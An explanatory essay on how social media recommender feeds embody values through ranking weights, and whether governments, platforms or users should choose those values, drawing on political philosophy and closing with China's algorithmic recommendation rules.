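# Who should set the shared values in social media feeds: governments, platforms or users

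## How a feed comes to embody values

A social media feed is the ordered list of posts or videos that a platform shows a user. A platform is a company's service, such as Facebook, YouTube, TikTok or X (formerly Twitter), where users post content and the company's software distributes it. The software that selects and orders the posts is called a recommender system. Unlike a search engine, it usually works without a query from the user, so it has to infer what to show them.

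Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) traces how feeds changed over two decades. At first, users saw posts from the accounts they had subscribed to. Platforms then added resharing, which let posts spread beyond the original poster's followers. Twitter introduced a ranked feed in 2016, and on TikTok the software now picks almost everything users see, whether or not they have heard of the person posting.

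When software orders the posts in a feed, someone has to define what counts as a good post, and any definition puts some values ahead of others. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2024) defines a value as whatever a person or group considers important in life. People disagree about whether the state, the company that runs the platform, or the people who use it should choose those values for a society.

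### From a pool of posts to an ordered list

Most large recommender systems share a broad design, which Stray and colleagues describe in stages. First, the company removes posts that break its rules. When a user opens the app, the software narrows the remaining items, possibly billions, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates that might suit that user. X (2026) explains in the notes to its published code that its candidates are recent posts from accounts the user follows and posts from elsewhere on the service that a model matches to the user's history. A post dropped at this stage isn't considered later, even if it would have scored well.

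Next, the software predicts how the user would react to each candidate post. X's notes of May 2026 list fifteen reactions, including likes, replies, reposts and follows, as well as negative ones such as mutes, blocks and reports. Such measurable reactions are called engagement. Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute explains that companies rely on engagement for a practical reason. They may want advertising revenue, contented users or something more civic, but when the software must pick the next post, they can measure clicks and not those goals. Companies also predict survey answers. Facebook has asked samples of users whether particular posts were worth their time, and a model can learn to predict how other users would have answered.

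A list has only one order, so the predictions have to become one number, the ranking score. The usual method is a weighted sum:

ranking score = Σ (weight × predicted outcome)

The sum includes every outcome that the software predicts. For example, the software might score two posts for one reader. One is an angry argument, with a 0.20 chance that the reader replies and a 0.30 chance that they would rate it worth their time. The other is an explainer about local news, for which those chances are 0.05 and 0.60. If a reply has a weight of 1 and a good rating has a weight of 0.2, the argument scores (1 × 0.20) + (0.2 × 0.30) = 0.26. The table shows the other scores.

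| Post | Chance of a reply | Chance of a "worth my time" rating | Score with weights 1 and 0.2 | Score with weights 0.2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry argument | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Local news explainer | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.61 |

The last two columns use the same posts and the same reader, but their different weights put a different post first in each. The argument ranks first whenever a reply weighs more than twice as much as a good rating. Whoever sets that ratio is choosing between values, in this case between lively exchange and the reader's own considered judgement of what was worth reading. Equal weights are also a choice, and they put the explainer first, 0.65 to 0.50.

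Real weights are harder to read than these. Twitter published its formula in 2023, a first for a major platform according to Narayanan's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute). In August 2026 X released a fuller version with working weights. According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code, a like has a weight of 0.5 and a reply 5, while copying a post's link counts 40 times as much as a like. Antipov (2026) reports the same figure for links in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*.

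Each weight is multiplied by the predicted chance that a particular viewer will react to a post, not by the number of people who have already reacted, so rare reactions need large weights to affect the score noticeably. A report to the moderators has a weight of about minus 234, and a like has a weight of 0.5. If the software puts the chance of a report at one in a thousand, the score falls by 0.234, roughly what a 47 per cent chance of a like would add. Some people wrongly concluded from the weights that one report cancels 468 likes.

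Companies also change the weights. CSMaP's *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* relays the 2023 figures, which gave a like half the weight of a retweet and a reply 27 times the weight of a retweet. A reply therefore counted 54 times as much as a like in 2023, but only ten times as much as a like by August 2026. Some of that shift may be recalibration, since the prediction models changed too, and it's impossible to tell from the numbers alone whether the company was making a technical correction or had changed its mind about what the feed is for.

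Companies adjust the scores for policy reasons before they assemble the feed. On JOPR's reading, X lowers the scores of an author's posts after the first. The second post keeps 62.5 per cent of its score, the third 43.75 per cent, and so on down to a floor of 25 per cent. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow lose a quarter of their score. The software then picks 50 posts for 35 places, because separate visibility rules will remove some.

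Platforms can also demote a post without removing it, and small demotions can have large effects. For the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan simulated how a post spreads through a network. A 10 per cent cut in the chance that users would notice the post in their feeds barely changed its reach, but a 20 per cent cut reduced its reach tenfold. He warns against taking the particular numbers seriously because his model is simple, but concludes that the effect of demotion can be sudden and hard to predict. People may not notice that their posts have been demoted, because the reach of ordinary posts varies so much.

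In the last step, an A/B test, the company gives the new ranking to one random group of users, leaves another group with the old one, and compares the two. In *Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms*, a commentary mostly by Stanford researchers, Bernstein, Christin and colleagues (2023) point out that companies mainly compare how many people open the app each day or month, and how often they open it. So a value already written into the weights can still be dropped at this stage. Facebook once tried to push down posts that its users judged "bad for the world" but gave up because people then used Facebook less.

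Stray and colleagues, several of whom work or have worked at large platforms, describe how such conflicts usually end. If a change makes the feed more diverse but lowers engagement, teams made up entirely of company employees negotiate over whether the gain in diversity is worth the loss. They may then set a numerical limit on how much later changes can reduce that gain.

### Why no feed is neutral

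A feed that dropped the score and showed posts in order of time would still favour some accounts, those that post often. Position matters a great deal because users rarely reach the end of the list. Instagram reported that its users saw only 30 per cent of the posts in their feeds in 2016. Suppose someone follows ten accounts, nine of which post once a day while the tenth posts 21 times at even intervals. If the reader gets through nine of the day's 30 posts, about six of them will come from the tenth account.

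X ranks posts lower when their author already appears in the feed, which has the opposite effect. This protects variety but disadvantages prolific authors and readers who want to see everything a favourite author posts. Equal reach for everyone is hard to define, though it sounds fairer than either rule. Bernstein and colleagues ask whether "equal" would mean equal access to one's own followers or an audience of equal size. If one person has a hundred followers and a celebrity has a million, the two definitions lead to very different feeds.

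A company also can't stay neutral by only removing harmful material. In the preprint of *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) observe that a rule against false news doesn't determine which true stories to select. The software still needs an objective for choosing among the material that remains.

People's behaviour can differ from their values, which weakens the defence that engagement ranking imposes nothing because each person's own behaviour determines what they see. Bernstein and colleagues cite research showing that Americans prize positive emotions over negative ones and mostly post cheerful things, yet respond more to other people's posts when those carry anger, disgust or fear. What people say they want to see (their stated preferences) then differs from what their behaviour suggests they want (their revealed preferences), and a feed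 built on clicks follows their revealed preferences. Behaviour is also a less accurate measure for some people than for others. Stray and colleagues note that older people may read more slowly, so a system that treats reading time as a sign of satisfaction will overestimate how much they enjoyed a post.

Bernstein and colleagues regard it as unsettled whether serving individual engagement strengthens a society or harms it. Engagement ranking can connect members of a marginalised group who would not otherwise have found one another, but it can also give their harassers an audience.

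The visible weights don't capture all the values in a feed. X claims in its notes that it has removed nearly all hand-written rules and now relies on a model that learns relevance from what users have engaged with. That means some preferences are inside the model, where nobody can read them off a list. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a comment from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, raises this doubt about the role of X's AI model, Grok. Kumari (2026) reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X has withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, saying that spammers would exploit them.

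Every feed embodies values in the sense that its order serves some ends better than others. This doesn't mean that its designers intended those ends, or that the feed changes what anyone believes. Narayanan attributes most of the problems people blame on "the algorithm" to software and human behaviour together, and it takes experiments to determine how much the software contributes.

### Individual and shared values

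Bernstein and colleagues argue that the values in present feeds centre on the individual user, especially personal agency, enjoyment and stimulation. Those are real goods, and people join social media for them. Shared values, such as civil peace and an informed public, concern how a whole society fares, so one person's feed settings can't secure them. Someone who mutes every political quarrel may have a calmer evening, but this won't calm their town if their neighbours' feeds still reward quarrelling, and they will still live under the council those neighbours help to elect.

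Values also conflict with one another. Stray and colleagues compiled 32 of them under six themes, from usefulness and well-being to public discourse, and describe several conflicts. Free expression can conflict with safety, because some people may feel threatened if others can say anything they like. Protecting privacy may mean not inferring that a user has a disease, even where an early warning would help. Entertainment satisfies people immediately, while the benefits of being well informed come slowly and go partly to others. In their hardest case, a user who probably has an eating disorder asks for dieting videos, and the platform must decide whether to refuse if research shows that such videos harm people with that condition.

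About 40 people responded to the invitation to the workshop that led to the list, and nearly all who took part were based in the United States. Stray and colleagues expected this bias and added ideas from feminist ethics and African philosophy to offset it. Even so, a group in another country might have drawn up a different list.

Bernstein and colleagues want platforms to build shared values directly into the ranking score. They would start with a measure that social scientists have already tested, such as a survey scale for support of partisan violence, and turn it into instructions for a language model to rate posts. They would check the model's ratings against those of trained people, then weight them in the score alongside likes and replies. Experiments have since tried rankings of this kind. The technique makes the choice of values explicit but no easier. Pushing down likely misinformation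 may help democracy, but it may also bury material that part of the population trusts and wants. A platform that plays down politics to keep its users happy also takes a position on democracy, though Bernstein and colleagues leave open whether that position is for or against it.

### Who decides

Bernstein and colleagues ask, "Who gets to decide which of a society's values to prioritize?" They wonder whether a single chief executive should have that power over a platform's discourse, how far a government should or lawfully could intervene, and whether platforms might hand the controls to users, but they leave the question open. Stray and colleagues begin their account of company practice after the values have been chosen, and list choosing them as a major open problem.

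Governments, platforms or users could set the values in a feed. Under state control, a government decides which values feeds must promote or suppress. The extreme form is totalitarian control, in which the state claims authority over all public values and allows no independent body to contest it. Under platform control, the company or its owner decides, within the law, what the ranking rewards. Users can decide individually or collectively. Under user choice, each person determines what ranks their own feed, through settings or by picking a provider. The provider may be middleware, an independent ranking or filtering service that sits between the user and the platform. Under collective user decision, users vote, rate or deliberate together on a rule that applies to all of them.

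Governments, platforms and users can all shape the same feed. X's code contains a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections. On JOPR's reading, it removes certain posts from recommendations to comply with electoral law, but treats posts differently if they come from accounts the user follows. A legislature wrote the law, a company turned it into software, and the user's choice of accounts to follow changes the result. By September 2026, X had begun to tell authors when local laws had reduced their posts' visibility, as Washenko (2026) reports in *X now tells users when local laws have reduced their posts' visibility*.

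Four tests make the cases comparable. The first is who can remove the decision-maker. Voters can dismiss an elected government, and shareholders can sometimes dismiss a chief executive, but being a user usually gives someone no power to dismiss either. The second is whether people can leave. Closing an account is easy, though the user leaves friends and followers behind. A government rule that binds every platform still applies when a user switches services, and escaping it may mean leaving the country.

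It also matters whether anyone notices errors and reverses them. That requires people who can see what the ranking does, a way to complain, and someone with the power and a reason to act on complaints. The remaining test is who is harmed by a bad decision, since it may be people who neither made it nor use the platform. Stray and colleagues point to Myanmar, where the military spread hate speech and disinformation about the Rohingya minority on social media. A Rohingya villager who had never used the app could not avoid that harm by changing a setting or closing an account.

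## Arguments about who has the right to decide

Having the right to decide is different from deciding well. In *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention* (2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar imagines an advanced AI system that governs all public communication, protects people from abuse, serves their interests and shares attention out fairly. He argues that people could still ask what gives it the right to rule. Somebody has to settle what counts as fair or as a healthy public debate, and evidence alone can't do that. Two towns could agree on every fact about hostile posts and still reasonably want different limits on them.

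He gives two reasons for caring who decides. One is individual liberty, since nobody should rule a person without a right to do so. This seems to favour letting users choose for themselves. The other is that groups should be able to shape the terms on which they live together. This principle, collective self-determination, seems to favour elected government.

### Elected governments

One argument for letting governments decide is that users cannot secure shared values such as civil peace through their own settings. A law can bind every platform in a country, while a company's rules apply only on its own service. Voters can also replace the people who passed the law.

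In *Justice as Fairness*, the American political philosopher John Rawls (2001) explains why the state's power is unusual. People normally enter a political society by birth and leave it by death, and he doesn't think a right to emigrate makes the state's authority voluntary. Yet in a constitutional democracy, this coercive power belongs to all citizens as equals. Nobody has such an equal share in a company's power over its feed. Lazar calls democratic authorisation "the gold standard of authority" for the same reason.

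The argument for letting governments decide doesn't cover every government. Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) is about AI in general, a category that includes recommender systems. Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, argues that governing a territory doesn't by itself give someone the right to determine how people use AI there. He adds that some practices are oppressive even when most of a society supports them.

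Rawls's *Political Liberalism* (1993) provides an objection to letting elected governments decide. He uses the term "comprehensive doctrine" for a view of what is valuable in human life as a whole, such as a religion or Marxism. As Gerald Gaus summarises the book in *Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political*, people who reason freely arrive at different doctrines, so a society can unite on a single one only if the state uses its power oppressively. Rawls's *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987) had already described this disagreement as a permanent feature of democratic culture that free institutions protect and may even increase.

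This also rules out some goals that liberals might like. Rawls counted John Stuart Mill's ideal of individuality and Immanuel Kant's ideal of autonomy as parts of comprehensive doctrines, because they concern what is valuable in life as a whole and not only in politics. Many citizens don't share these ideals, so he thought they couldn't serve as a public basis for justice. A government that ranked feeds to make people more independent-minded would therefore be imposing a doctrine, just like one that ranked them to make people more devout. This would be unreasonable even if the doctrine were true. For example, some Christians have believed that nobody outside the church can be saved. Rawls thought it would be unreasonable for them to enforce this belief with a power that belongs equally to people who reject it, though he didn't claim the belief was false.

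In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that people who silence an opinion assume they can't be mistaken. The opinion may be true, or partly true. Even if it's false, arguing against it helps people remember why they believe what they do. Demoting a post is milder than banning it, but it carries some of the same risk. If officials are wrong about a medicine and have told platforms to demote posts that disagree with them, fewer people will see the correction.

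Defenders of the state can reply that it may enforce a few shared rules without prescribing a view of the good life. Rawls proposed that citizens look for principles that apply only to their main institutions and that each person could support for their own reasons. He called such agreement an overlapping consensus. A Catholic might support a rule against threats of violence because human life is sacred, and an atheist because threats make people miserable. Similarly, a law could require every platform to offer a feed made only of posts from accounts the user follows, without telling anyone whom to follow.

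Gaus doubts that this escapes the problem. He argues that people who reason freely also disagree about most political questions, so a state can oppress them with political rules as well as religious ones. Past disputes over what counts as misinformation give his argument some support. Still, some rules decide more than others. A requirement to offer a following feed leaves nearly everything to users, while a requirement to promote "accurate" news has an official settle disputes about what is accurate. The second requirement needs much more justification, and calling it political does not justify it.

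Mill's argument also leaves room for government action. He thought people could act on an opinion that had survived open criticism, but shouldn't use their power to shield it from criticism. Governments' power over feeds makes this a particular risk, because people use feeds to criticise them. Lazar regards states as both the main guarantors of just communication and the biggest threat to it. He fears that accepting democratic control of online communication would make it easier for authoritarian governments to claim the same power. A government's rules can also affect people in other countries. Platforms sometimes respond to European Union rules by changing their practices everywhere, including for people who have no vote in Europe.

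He therefore wants elected governments to set a broad mandate and stay out of daily operations. Ministers could require platforms to reduce harassment, for instance, but couldn't choose which posts to demote. This leaves a good deal of control over feeds to whoever writes the ranking software.

### Platforms

One argument for letting platforms decide is that companies build and pay for their services, and nobody has to use them. On this view, a platform's owner may decide what the ranking rewards, much as a bookseller decides what to put in the window. Users who dislike the result can go to a competitor. Companies also have technical knowledge that legislatures lack. Engineers can use an A/B test to see the effect of a new ranking weight within days, whereas a law may take years to change.

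Companies can also appeal to freedom of expression. Lazar distinguishes between stopping someone from speaking and declining to help them find an audience. A state that jails an author does the first, and a platform that removes a post usually does the second. He thinks platforms should have considerable freedom to enforce their own rules, because people have a stronger claim to be left alone than to be helped. Some people go further and treat the ranking as the company's own speech. Private platforms can also protect citizens by giving them somewhere to organise that the government doesn't run.

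Lazar argues instead that platforms govern public communication without proper authority. They make rules, apply them and shape how people treat one another. Users' agreement to the terms when they joined does little to justify this power. Once most of someone's contacts are on a network, leaving it cuts the person off from them and doesn't create another public forum. He notes that many people stayed on Twitter despite the changes after its sale. Platforms can also harm people who never joined, and other people's consent doesn't justify that harm.

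This weakens each of the arguments for platform control. Competition works poorly when leaving a platform means losing an audience. Ownership may entitle a company to run its service, but not to harm others, just as a factory's owner isn't entitled to pollute the river. Engineers can use their technical knowledge to reduce angry replies, but not to decide how much anger a democracy should put up with. As for free expression, Lazar imagines a person, A, who governs B, C and D and helps determine whether some of them have power over the others. A can't claim that the rules are only self-expression and therefore none of the state's business.

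A company can appoint outsiders to check its decisions, but that may not change who holds the power. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, created an Oversight Board to review some of its moderation decisions. In Lazar's view, the board has arguably made some good judgements, but Meta determines what the board may consider and how to carry out the board's decisions.

The best defence of the platforms' authority is that somebody has to rank the posts today, and only the platforms can. Lazar accepts that competence and the lack of an alternative can give a company temporary authority, but he says it must aim at just communication and should help bring about regulation that would give its aims democratic backing. Few owners would be satisfied with this caretaker role. The argument also makes a company's claim depend on the country. A company has less reason to decide alone where an elected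 government can set a mandate and courts can restrain that government than where the government jails its critics.

### Users

User choice is appealing when people disagree about values. A devout person can fill their feed with sermons while their neighbour fills theirs with football, and neither needs the other's permission. Persuasion's *Attention Is Power* presents "freedom of attention" as part of the freedom of assembly or association, and argues that freedom of speech now depends on it. The right to speak is worth less if a few companies control what people hear.

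Autonomy in this sense means living by one's own values, and it includes the freedom to pick a dull or foolish feed. Mill's harm principle allows people to act as they wish unless they harm somebody else, and Gabriel uses it as an example of a rule that combines choice with limits. The principle supports user choice, but it also provides the main objection to it, which is that one person's choice of feed may harm other people.

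Suppose that 100 people can each choose a hostile feed. Each person who chooses it gains 1 unit of benefit, perhaps from the excitement of a fight, but also becomes ruder, which makes each of the other 99 people 0.02 units worse off. If *k* people choose the feed, each of them ends up with 1 − 0.02(*k* − 1), and everyone else ends up with −0.02*k*.

| People who choose the hostile feed | Result for each person who chooses it | Result for each person who doesn't |
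|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| 51 | 0.00 | −1.02 |
| 100 | −0.98 | – |

Each person is 1 unit better off choosing the hostile feed, whatever the others do. But if everyone chooses it, each person also loses 99 × 0.02 = 1.98 units and ends at minus 0.98, which is worse than if nobody had chosen it. Nobody can fix this by changing only their own settings, because a person who gives up the feed while the other 99 keep it falls from minus 0.98 to minus 1.98.

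Lazar describes a starker version, in which a man is trapped in a tank and will drown if it holds more than 700 litres. A thousand people each have a button that adds one litre and earns them a reward. No single litre would drown him, but together they do. Lazar thinks many online harms are like this, such as the harm done by a mass of individually innocuous likes on a post that insults someone. He is sceptical of middleware because it adds individual choice to a problem that individual choices helped to create.

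Supporters of user choice can answer that a shared problem calls for a shared limit, which doesn't have to cover the whole feed. The 100 people could agree to rule out the hostile feed and choose freely among the rest. Each would be 0.98 better off than if everyone chose the hostile feed. The limit can also be mild. Lazar thinks banning people for tiny contributions to a collective harm would be disproportionate, so he prefers that platforms show such posts to fewer people. He holds the platform responsible for combining the contributions.

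The size of the harm matters too. If each person's hostile feed took 0.01 from every other person instead of 0.02, everyone could choose it and still end up 0.01 ahead. Everyone would end up worse off only if the loss were above 1/99, or about 0.0101. People's concern for one another could also prevent the problem without any rule. With a loss of 0.02, the others lose 1.98 in total, so a person would turn down the hostile feed if they gave those losses slightly more than half the weight of their own gain (1/1.98, or about 0.505). Experiments can help to estimate such losses, but can't be used to settle which ones ought to count.

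That last question matters because the same sums could justify intolerance. If one of the 100 people is gay and enjoys a feed about gay life, and each of the other 99 disapproves by 0.02 units, their disapproval adds up to 1.98, nearly twice what the feed is worth to its reader. Gabriel warns against automatically counting preferences about how other people live, including their sexuality, because this can restrict their freedom. A rule against the hostile feed is therefore justified only if the 0.02 stands for something like intimidation, rather than annoyance that other people have different tastes.

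### Choices that the feed has shaped

Another objection to user choice is that the feed may have helped form the preferences people use to choose it. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster examined such preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable in which a fox can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called these preferences adaptive, because the fox has adjusted what it wants to what it can get. The fox's claim that it doesn't want grapes is therefore a poor reason to keep them out of reach.

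Gabriel cites a similar point from the economist Amartya Sen, that people with little opportunity or hope may come to accept having less than others. On social media, a user may be satisfied with a feed because they have never seen a better one. Repeated exposure could also change their tastes directly, rather than by leading them to settle for what is available. In one experiment in China, giving students access to news that censors had blocked wasn't enough to make them want to read it.

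In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) asks whether recommender systems help people be authentic or hinder them. He uses Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires (what a person wants) and second-order desires (what the person wants to want). A smoker, for example, may crave a cigarette but wish they didn't. For Brown, people are more authentic when they act on desires they endorse on reflection, and when they understand themselves.

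Behavioural data makes it hard to tell which desires people endorse. Brown imagines scrolling past one video and stopping at another for twelve seconds. He might have enjoyed it, hated it, found it eye-catching but a waste of time, or not watched it at all because his spouse was talking to him. A recommender system that records only the twelve seconds can't distinguish between these cases and may show him more such videos regardless.

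He also cites an experiment by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, who let people set limits on their phone use that they couldn't easily override. Without being paid, 78 per cent set binding limits and kept using them into the last weeks. The experiment cut screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. This is good evidence that people don't always endorse how long they spend on their phones, but weaker evidence about whether they endorse the values in their feeds.

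However, Brown thinks feeds can help people discover their desires as well as distort them. Netflix and Spotify kept recommending shows and music with lesbian or bisexual themes to the BBC journalist Ellie House, which prompted her to question her sexuality and realise that she was bisexual. But people can also draw the wrong conclusions about themselves from a feed. In Brown's invented example, a progressive Muslim woman called Farah sees many posts aimed at conservative Muslims. She concludes that she is behaving like one and pulls away from her relatives, although the software may have chosen the posts based only on her London neighbourhood.

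Brown's remedy is to give users more control and better explanations. A platform could ask people what they want to see, let them choose between several feeds, or let them tell a chatbot what to change. It could also explain whether "users like you" means people who behave similarly or people who live nearby. Brown acknowledges that many users ignore the controls they already have, and that engineers can't yet explain the most complex systems clearly. Control could also reduce self-knowledge. If House had always told Spotify exactly what to play, she might never have come across the music that made her think.

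A more general reply is that everyone's preferences are shaped by their surroundings, including those of officials and engineers, who use the same feeds as everyone else. Adaptive preferences are therefore a reason to improve the conditions in which people choose, and only a weak reason to let someone else choose for them. Elster suggested that if a person is free to do otherwise, their desire isn't merely the product of having no alternative. For feeds, this would mean that users have tried real alternatives and can easily switch back. A menu of unfamiliar options with the company's preferred one already selected doesn't meet that standard.

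### Three routes to fair principles

Since governments, platforms and users each have an incomplete claim to decide, it may be better to ask which rules people could accept despite their disagreements. Gabriel argues that the task is to find fair principles to build into machines, rather than the true moral theory, and he describes three ways to look for them. He says that even if somebody found the true theory, they couldn't expect to persuade everyone else, and imposing it through a powerful technology could become a form of domination.

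One approach extends Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus. Gabriel suggests starting with human rights because people in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions have found their own reasons to support them. Human rights could justify a rule against inciting violence in feeds, but they give less help in deciding how much local news to show. Rights against being harmed have wide support but leave many decisions open, while rights to receive particular goods give more guidance but have less support. People may also agree less than they appear to. Gabriel cites a study of 84 AI ethics documents, which found that they shared principles such as fairness and transparency but differed over what these meant. Private companies had written the largest share of the documents.

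Another approach is to ask what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", Rawls's term for an imagined position in which they don't know their own moral beliefs or their place in society. Someone who might turn out to be a celebrity, a newcomer or the target of a hate campaign has reason to consider the interests of all three. Gabriel thinks people in this position would probably want AI to be safe, and might want opportunities for human control and special concern for the worst-off. Lazar applies some of Rawls's ideas directly to attention, proposing that speakers should have a fair opportunity to reach an audience, whatever their race or sex, and that platforms should take particular care not to give marginalised groups a worse service. Since nobody can stand behind the veil, philosophers have to work out what people there would choose, and they may disagree about that as well.

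Social choice theory studies how to combine people's actual views into a collective decision, for example by adding up preferences or holding a vote. Gabriel notes that individual preferences are often inconsistent, and that no rule for combining them meets every reasonable condition. Majority votes can even produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. He still sees an advantage in voting, because a principle people have actually endorsed is more binding than one supported only by good arguments. He discusses a proposal to reserve such endorsement for an AI system's highest-level rules and delegate the rest. On a platform, users or citizens might vote on whether to limit hostile posts, and engineers would then set the ranking weights.

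People could combine these routes by using the veil of ignorance to draft a rule, checking whether groups with different beliefs can support it, and then voting on it. However, this doesn't settle who should get a vote. A platform's users live in many countries, and its feed also affects people who don't use the platform.

### Fixing a society's values

Giving any one party the right to decide might also make its values very hard to change. Lamerton's *Recommender Alignment for Lock-In*, written for the group Formation Research, defines lock-in as keeping a feature of the world, usually a harmful part of human culture, stable for a long time. A totalitarian regime that holds a society's values in place is one example. Feeds could contribute if they hid criticism of the values they promoted. People would then hear fewer reasons to change those values and eventually might not look for any.

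This could happen without a dictator. Lamerton imagines Alice, who slightly prefers blue to green and clicks on more blue posts. Her feed shows her more blue and less green, until she has forgotten much of what she knew about green. The same could happen under user choice if Alice asked for blue posts herself. A majority of users could also vote for blue and leave everyone else with little chance of seeing anything different. Companies seem less likely to keep one set of values for decades, given how often they change their weights, but one company's decision can affect billions of people at once.

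The evidence that feeds could lock in a society's values is weak. Lamerton concedes that research on whether recommender systems increase polarisation is inconclusive, and cites a study in which YouTube amplified extreme content but Reddit and Gab didn't. Even a clear effect on polarisation wouldn't show that a feed could hold a society's values in place for generations. Parents, teachers and friends also influence people's values, though a government that controls schools and newspapers as well as feeds could limit that influence.

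The worry still deserves some weight because the damage would be hard to undo. Gabriel points out that people in the past accepted serious injustices and that people today may be making similar mistakes. He therefore advises against tying AI too closely to present morality. If governments in 1750 could have tuned feeds to Europe's prevailing values, they would probably have ranked arguments against slavery very low.

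Lamerton recommends avoiding central control of content and any measure that works by suppressing disagreement. Dividing control can make collective harms like the hostile feed harder to limit. But a shared limit doesn't have to silence its opponents. A law could require platforms to demote threats while leaving them free to recommend posts that call the law a mistake. If platforms had to demote those posts too, voters would be less likely to find out that the law was failing, and less likely to repeal it.

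## China: the state writes values into feed rules

China's government requires platforms to promote particular values as well as remove posts that break the law. Its main rules for feeds are the Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions, in force since 1 March 2022. *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022) is an English translation. Four government agencies issued the provisions together, and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, coordinates their enforcement. The provisions cover social media, search engines, shopping sites and the software that assigns orders to delivery riders.

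### What the Provisions require

One purpose of the Provisions, listed in Article 1, is to promote socialist core values, twelve terms that the Communist Party has publicised since 2012. They include patriotism and harmony, as well as freedom, equality and democracy. But the party decides what the words mean, so a platform has little to gain from arguing that a post criticising the party served democracy.

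Article 6 makes this purpose a duty by requiring platforms to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and "vigorously disseminate positive energy". Lu and Pan (2022), in *The Pervasive Presence of Chinese Government Content on Douyin Trending Videos*, explain that "positive energy" began as an internet catchphrase for anything uplifting. Since 2013, President Xi Jinping and other officials have used it to promote patriotism, good behaviour and support for the state's ideology. One positive-energy topic on Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, was about a delivery man saving six people who had fainted.

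Article 11 names the places where platforms must display content that fits mainstream values, including front pages, hot search terms, topic lists and pop-up windows. A hot search list shows users which topics supposedly get the most attention, so a topic on it can reach far more people than a post in one person's feed. The Provisions don't set a weight for approved values or reserve a share of the places for them. A company could raise the ranking scores of suitable posts or have employees pick them by hand. If a patriotic video scored 0.17 and a celebrity's video scored 0.26, the company would have to add more than 0.09 to the patriotic video's score to put it first, and users' predicted reactions would no longer determine the order.

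Under Article 9 of the Provisions, a platform that finds unlawful information must stop its spread, keep a record and report it to the regulator. Harmful information needn't be illegal, but platforms must limit it under separate rules on online content. Article 10 bars platforms from recording keywords of either kind among a user's interests, so their recommender systems mustn't learn from a user who keeps looking for such posts.

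Article 13 prohibits platforms from distributing news from organisations the state has not approved. Article 14 prohibits companies from hiding information or manipulating hot search lists to influence public opinion. Under Articles 11 and 14 together, companies must intervene in the lists for the state's purposes but may not do so for their own.

A company must file details of its algorithm within ten working days of launching a service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. The filing covers the type of algorithm, its use and the company's assessment of it. Once the documents are complete, the regulator has 30 working days to issue a filing number, which the company must display. Companies don't need approval for every new ranking weight, but officials can inspect their systems and order corrections. Companies have to tell the public only the basic principles, purposes and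 main workings of their algorithms.

Article 17 gives users some control. Platforms must let them delete the labels that the software uses to target them, and must also let them turn off personalisation, an option that the European Union later required large platforms to offer too. However, Article 11 makes no exception for people who turn personalisation off, so the state's choice of values still applies to their feeds.

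A company that fails to offer the off switch and refuses to correct this can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, but the Provisions set no fixed fine for breaching the duties about values in Articles 6 and 11. Article 32 leaves those breaches to other laws and regulations, some of which carry much larger penalties. *Kuaishou Fined US$16.5 Million Over Pornographic Livestreaming* (Guo, 2026) reports that, over illegal livestreams and security failures, the Beijing regulator fined the video platform Kuaishou 119.1 million yuan, which is 1,191 times the largest fine in the Provisions.

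### From Toutiao and Weibo to a national rule

The regulator was already telling companies in 2017 to "actively promote socialist core values." Human Rights Watch (2017) reported that the government then shut down dozens of celebrity gossip accounts, which tens of millions of people followed.

In January 2018, officials summoned representatives of Weibo, a microblogging platform similar to X, over vulgar, misleading and discriminatory posts. Weibo removed its hot search list and trending topics for a week, according to Sixth Tone's *Don’t Highlight the Hype, Internet Office Tells Weibo*. When the list returned, it had a new section for officially approved news, called "New Era" after one of Xi's slogans.

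Toutiao, a news app owned by ByteDance, depended even more on personalised ranking. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, had argued that a technology company shouldn't impose its own values on readers. *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, objected in 2017 to letting algorithms decide what people read. In April 2018, regulators ordered app stores to remove Toutiao for three weeks and told ByteDance to close Neihan Duanzi, its joke-sharing app. Zhang apologised publicly for content that conflicted with socialist core values and promised to expand the content review team from 6,000 to 10,000 people.

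In September 2019, the regulator turned these demands into general draft rules on online content. The draft covered recommendation algorithms and prominent places such as front pages and hot search lists. The final version took effect in March 2020 and counts exaggerated headlines and the hyping of scandals as harmful information. Capital FM (2025) notes that the rules have remained the legal basis for later campaigns. The 2022 Provisions added detailed duties for recommender systems, and in August 2023 separate measures extended the duty to uphold socialist core values to generative AI.

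### How companies guess at the line

The Provisions don't define "mainstream value orientations" or "positive energy", and Article 34 leaves interpretation to the agencies that issued the rules. A company therefore has to guess which posts officials will dislike. If it leaves up the wrong post, it could lose a trending list or face a large fine, whereas if it removes an acceptable one, it loses a little advertising revenue and perhaps receives a complaint.

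Suppose a company earns 1 yuan from each of 1,000 posts, and faces a penalty worth 1,000 yuan for each post it leaves up that officials object to. If officials would object to only two of the posts, but the company can't tell which two, leaving them all up would earn 1,000 yuan and cost 2,000 in penalties. The company would be better off removing all 1,000, including the 998 acceptable ones.

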